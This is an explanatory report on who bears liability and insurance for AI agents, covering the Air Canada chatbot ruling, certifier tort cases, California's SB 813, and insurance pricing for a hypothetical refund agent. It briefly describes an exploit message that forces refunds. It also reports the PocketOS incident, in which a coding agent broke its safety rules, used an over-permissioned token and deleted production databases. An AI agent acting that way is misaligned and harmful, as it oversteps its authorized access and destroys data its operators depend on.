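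The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the application.

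To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that relying on it caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A deployer therefore can't count on avoiding liability for what its agent says just because the correct policy appears elsewhere on its site.

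The tribunal in the Air Canada case did not base its decision on how often the chatbot was wrong. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not decide whether good test results would have shown reasonable care. This was also a small claims decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the policy allows 30. She sends it back on day 45. If the shop refuses to pay, she has a claim much like Moffatt's. If the agent pays, that counts as a forbidden refund under the certificate, even though the shop may have owed her the money.

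A certificate could help the shop show that it took care, but it could also show that the shop knew to expect some mistakes. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If the agent misstates the deadline in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, has a million conversations a year, and costs a customer $100 with each mistake, customers lose $10,000 a year. If the shop could prevent all of these mistakes with a $2,000-a-year check that inserts the right deadline, it would look careless without one, however low its certified error rate. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable rate in advance, which would give courts a clearer benchmark.

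### When someone can sue the issuer

Most people who rely on a certificate have no contract with the issuer. US courts have nevertheless let some of them sue.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes she had bought because they carried the Good Housekeeping seal. Hearst, which published Good Housekeeping magazine, said it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A California appeals court allowed her to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, because Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and wanted shoppers to rely on the seal.

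The court rejected strict liability, however. It reasoned that Hearst might have approved a sound design and one pair might still have been defective. Only the makers and suppliers should be liable for such a pair, unless the endorser claimed to have examined each one. For an issuer, a single gift card refund within the certified rate resembles the one defective pair. The issuer can strengthen this defense by writing that it tested a random sample of conversations from a stated period, but it loses the defense if it writes "every refund verified."

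Underwriters Laboratories had tested and approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim against the laboratory before trial. The court relied on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that section, someone who takes on a service needed to protect other people can be liable for physical harm caused by performing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the risk, the service was a duty the client owed to those people, or the harm came from reliance on the service.

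The injured person need not have read the certificate, since it can be enough that the manufacturer relied on the test. A disclaimer in small print is therefore weak protection in such cases. The scope of the work the issuer agreed to do matters more. If the issuer agreed to test only refund decisions and told the shop so, the shop could hardly claim to have relied on the issuer to check advice about electrical goods.

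Section 324A covers only physical harm. Financial loss falls under section 552, which applies to anyone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information for others to use in their transactions. The issuer is generally liable only to the people it meant to guide, or knew that its client meant to guide, and only for the kind of transaction it had in mind. Those people must also have been justified in relying on the information.

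Suppose the payment company read the certificate and agreed to bear half the cost of forbidden refunds. At the certified rate, its share would be at most $100,000 a year, but the true rate turns out to be 0.3%, which could raise its share to $300,000. If the issuer let the vendor repeat the test until it passed, the company could claim the extra $200,000 from the issuer. If the issuer tested carefully and the provider later changed the model, the company would probably get nothing from the issuer, especially if the certificate listed the model by "name only."

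An issuer can use section 552 as a drafting guide. The certificate should name who is meant to rely on it, the decision it is meant to support, and the conditions under which the figure holds. A shopper who sees the seal on a website would then have difficulty claiming for financial loss. But stating that the certificate "is not a guarantee" does not excuse an issuer that misstates how many conversations it tested.

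### Duties after signing

European courts have considered how closely a certifier has to watch its client. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until regulators discovered it in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system under EU rules and visited regularly, but announced the visits in advance. A patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

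In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers under the EU's medical device rules had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court that year, but in another case in 2020 the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue such a certifier. French courts disagreed with each other, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law has since made unannounced visits compulsory for many medical devices.

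An issuer can learn from the dispute even though the rules for medical devices do not apply to the refund agent. If the issuer reviewed only the shop's procedures, the certificate should state that it did not test the agent. The certificate should also state whether the issuer will check anything after signing. The issuer is in the most danger if it receives a warning, such as an alert that the model has changed, and leaves the certificate in force without investigating.

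Issuers can also face legal action when no customer has been injured. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it recertified every company each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The case concerned TRUSTe's claims about its own work, so it did not matter whether the websites had mishandled anyone's data. Similarly, an issuer that advertises quarterly tests of the refund agent has to run them, and a disclaimer about the agent's behavior would not excuse a missed test.

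### Certification as a shield against lawsuits

Some people want certification to protect companies from lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813 began as the most prominent attempt. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill.

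Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. Independent experts could update their standards faster, and companies would have a reason to submit to them. A developer would also know in advance what it had to do, whereas a court decides what was reasonable only after the harm has occurred.

In its analysis, the committee warned that a company could notice serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, put it on the road anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian the system killed. It also warned that companies deploying certified products would have a reason not to look for problems, because what they found could be used to prove intent, and that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that a company that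 took care does not need immunity, because a defendant can already tell a court that it followed good industry standards.

Industry groups opposed the bill too, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet preferred existing standards bodies such as ISO.

The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

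| Version | Weight of the certificate or audit in court | Position of an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defense against all but intentional misconduct | Loses even with proof of carelessness |
| Amended in spring 2025 | A presumption that the developer took care | Can overcome it with contrary evidence, and can still sue the deployer as before |
| Signed in September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | The court weighs the audit with everything else |

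The amended version offered developers little extra protection. Contrary evidence could overturn its presumption, and a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

The final law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is voluntary. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations." These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

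Similar ideas have reached other legislatures. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to promote its approach in several states.

- **Ohio:** A bill before the Ohio Legislature would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for verified AI. Its last recorded step was a referral to committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50.
- **Virginia:** A law signed in April 2026 orders a study of verification bodies, as Fathom (2026) announced.
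- **Connecticut:** The legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, also according to Fathom.
- **Illinois:** A bill would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet further conditions. It went to a Senate committee in February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444*).
- **Congress:** The proposed RISE Act would give developers immunity from civil suits if they met disclosure rules, such as publishing a technical description of the model, as VentureBeat explains.

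California's final rule suits a certificate for a stochastic agent better than immunity would. A failure-rate bound describes an average over many conversations, but a court has to decide about one of them. The refund agent could pass a careful test and still give untested advice to the customer with the electric blanket. A legislature that wants to give certified companies a presumption of care could limit it to the failure event that the issuer tested and to the period when the certified configuration was still running.

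## Insuring a certified agent

Whoever is liable for the refund agent's mistakes can pay an insurer to bear the cost. To set a price, the insurer needs to know how often the agent fails and how much a failure can cost. A behavioral certificate can help with both, but neither the certificate nor the policy makes the agent safe.

### A promise to pay

A certificate contains factual claims, whereas a warranty or an insurance policy is a promise to pay if a defined event happens. An insurer can keep that promise even if the agent fails every day, as long as the premiums cover the losses. If a vendor advertises its agent as insured, the payment company learns that it might recover some money, but not that forbidden refunds are rare.

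The vendor could give the shop a warranty on the certified rate. If an audit found forbidden refunds in 0.3% of a year's conversations, the vendor would pay for the 2,000 failures above the certified 0.1%, up to $400,000, and the shop would not have to prove that anyone was careless. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re has insured warranties like this since 2018 under the name aiSure. Other policies cover the shop directly, either for its own losses (first-party insurance) or for what it owes to other people (liability insurance).

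Any such promise is reliable only if there is enough money to honor it. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed scheme in which the company providing an agent posts collateral before the agent can use a customer's money. An underwriter can also charge a premium and commit to reimbursing the customer.

### The refund agent's expected loss

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula for agents. The report's lead author works for AIUC, which sells this insurance, and the co-authors include insurers, brokers and researchers from AI companies. At the center of the formula is the expected loss, which is the cost of a failure times its probability times the amount of use. For the refund agent, this is at most

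$200 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = $200,000 a year

Like the certificate, this bound holds at 95% confidence and only for conversations similar to those tested. The full formula also adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the risk of many clients failing together, then divides by 1 minus the profit margin. With no adjustments and a 30% margin, the premium would be about $286,000.

The shop would be foolish to pay that, because it can budget for a steady loss of $200,000 itself. A policy with a yearly deductible of $250,000 would make more sense. At the certified rate, the shop's losses would almost never reach the deductible. The insurer would pay only if the rate were higher, so the shop would in effect be insuring itself against a certificate that was wrong because the test had missed something, or outdated because something had changed since.

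An exploit could quickly make the certificate outdated. Suppose somebody discovers a message that always produces a $200 refund, and people use it in 50,000 of the year's conversations. The failure rate rises to at least 5%, or 50 times the certified limit, and the loss could reach $10 million. The original test could still have been sound, since none of the sampled customers knew the message.

The payment company's daily total would stop most of this. At $20,000 a day, taking $10 million would require 500 days.

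| What limits the loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Certified rate and $200 cap, with use as tested | $200,000 a year on average |
| $200 cap alone, with the exploit in 50,000 conversations | $10 million |
| Daily total, if the shop notices after a week | $140,000 in that week |
| Daily total, if nobody notices | $7.3 million a year |

Testing bounds how often an agent fails, and enforced limits bound how severe the failures can be. When many failures share one cause, the tested frequency no longer applies, but the enforced limits still do.

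Trout and colleagues would use red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, to find the upper end of the severity. But a tester who extracts $5,000 has proved only that an attacker can take at least that much, and the next attacker may take more. A guarantee needs a maximum loss, which the insurer can get only from an enforced limit.

The policy's wording also affects what the insurer owes after an exploit. Suppose the deductible is $1,000 per loss. If the 50,000 refunds count as separate losses of $200, the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss, it pays nearly $10 million, or the policy's limit if that is lower. Insurers call the wording that settles this an aggregation clause. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state what makes several losses count as one,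 such as a shared bad dataset.

### The same model at many clients

An insurer normally relies on its clients making claims at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the shops use the same model and the claims come from one flaw in it, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs far more capital.

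This is a realistic concern, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurance Times (2026) reports that the risk analytics firm CyberCube has also warned about clients' shared dependence on a few providers. Trout and colleagues point out that providers offer several families of models, and that most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most when the first model stops working, but an exploit may go unnoticed, in which case nobody would switch. The backup is also a different configuration, which the certificate does not cover unless the issuer tested it too.

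Enforced limits still help the insurer here. If each of the 1,000 shops had its own $20,000 daily total, they could lose at most $20 million a day between them.

For now, Trout and colleagues consider it most workable for insurers to exclude losses that originate in the provider's model, including hallucinations and outages. This could exclude much of what the shop wants to insure. If the agent refunds a gift card despite a clear prompt against it, the insurer could blame the model. To check, a claims adjuster might rerun the conversation on the model without the shop's software and examine the prompt and retrieved documents. But if the provider has since updated the model, the adjuster would be testing a different one. The shop needs good logs and, ideally, an attested record of which weights ran.

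### What insurers sell

When the coding platform Lovable obtained AIUC-1 certification in August 2026, *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* (Stan, 2026) reported that customers of a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, for the failures the standard is meant to prevent. But Leung and colleagues list the product as liability insurance with a $50 million limit. A liability insurer normally pays only once the vendor owes the customer money, so the payment company should ask whether the policy insures it directly or only protects the vendor.

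Cowbell will offer a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents, starting January 1, 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it covers an "AI Incident," such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, or producing inaccurate output. The policy can pay for investigating the incident, for customers' claims, and for money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions, or failed controls. The 50,000 exploit refunds would probably qualify as manipulation. Coverage for an ordinary gift-card refund is less clear, because the shop had authorized the agent to pay up to $200 without approval and every control worked.

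Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, adds that the underwriters consider how well a business can observe its agents, how much authority it gives them, and how it governs them. The enforced limits in a certificate would help underwriters judge how much authority an agent has. Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means state regulators have not approved its wording or price and no state fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

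**Harbor**, a San Francisco startup, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad calls, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It has raised $10 million, the same amount a single shop could lose to the exploit without a daily total. A client should therefore ask what other funds back Harbor's promise.

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. According to public materials, AIUC's product covered 44 of the threats, the most of any product. The researchers warn that such materials show what insurers advertise, not what they would pay on a claim, and that the contracts are generally not public. Buyers should therefore ask to see the contract.

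They should also ask what happens when the certificate lapses. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer can refuse a claim because certification has lapsed. When the shop's employee changed the return deadline from 30 days to 60, the manifest no longer matched the agent. If the policy requires a valid certificate, that edit could leave the shop uninsured, even for losses unrelated to the deadline.

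### Exclusions in general liability policies

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies that do not mention AI, known as "silent" cover. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries and property damage that a business causes to others.

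The exclusion would make little difference to forbidden refunds, which are financial losses that general liability insurance does not normally cover. It could matter a great deal to the customer whose electric blanket caught fire after the agent called it safe. The new wording can exclude harms like her burns and the damage to her bedroom, so the shop might have to pay her from its own funds.

Some exclusions go further. W. R. Berkley has filed one that Leung and colleagues describe as absolute, for several kinds of policy, including directors' and professional liability. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. They consider exclusions a healthy correction to policies that were never priced for AI risk, but warn that exclusions alone leave businesses without cover.

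### The PocketOS deletion

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The backups were gone too, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had broken its safety rules and used an access token with too many permissions. Nobody had attacked the company.

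A company in that position might try several policies:

| Policy | Why it might pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Leading insurers now add wording for security failures caused by AI | The agent used valid credentials, and many policies assume an intruder |
| Technology errors and omissions, for failures of a technology service | Customers might claim for their lost records | It mainly covers customers' claims, and often excludes or underinsures a company's own AI |
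| General liability | Customers might call the lost records damaged property | Standard wordings do not treat data as tangible property, and the insurer may have excluded AI |
| Standalone AI insurance | Exceeding authorized scope is one of Cowbell's triggers | Cowbell's policy was not yet available |

Even a policy that covers an AI claim may pay little. Salangsang gives the example of $5 million in cyber insurance that pays only $500,000 on such a claim because of a lower limit inside the policy.

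A low failure rate would have been little comfort to PocketOS. The refund agent and a coding agent could both fail once in 1,000 tasks, but a failure by the refund agent costs the shop at most $200, while a failure by the coding agent can destroy a company's records. A token that could not delete databases would have limited the damage, whatever the agent's failure rate.

### Whether insurers will discipline certifiers

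Trout and colleagues argue, as AIUC's founders do for their own scheme, that insurers have a reason to insist on good tests because they pay for failures, whereas an assurance firm collects its fee either way. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address fire hazards from electrical equipment, and its mark became a practical test of whether a product was insurable. Malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled data on claims and developed safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. The death rate among anesthesia patients fell from 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to about a tenth of that by the 1990s, though better equipment and training presumably helped too.

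The record in cyber insurance is less encouraging. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security, and that competition for customers can weaken the security requirements insurers set. In a survey of German businesses, insured companies' losses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but this may be partly because careful companies are more likely to buy insurance.

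Insurers also have little claims history for agents. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, so data is starting to arrive. Until there is more, Trout and colleagues would base prices partly on test results. They note that nuclear insurers, when data was scarce, estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. But those insurers sent their own engineers to inspect the plants, while an insurer that only copies the failure rate from a certificate adds no check of its own.

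Claims also may not reveal an error in the certificate. With a $250,000 deductible, the refund agent's insurer would receive no claim whether the true rate was 0.1% or 0.01%. The insurer would need the shop's monthly audit counts to tell which rate was correct.

Exclusions and limits weaken the incentive further. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model has little financial reason to test for them. An insurer with a $1 million policy limit pays the same for a $2 million loss as for a $10 million one. Salangsang reports that Aon, a large insurance broker, has warned that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many clients.

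Insurers are therefore more likely to be strict about the refund agent's caps than about its model. An underwriter can test the $20,000 daily cap in an afternoon, and without that cap one exploit could use up the whole policy.
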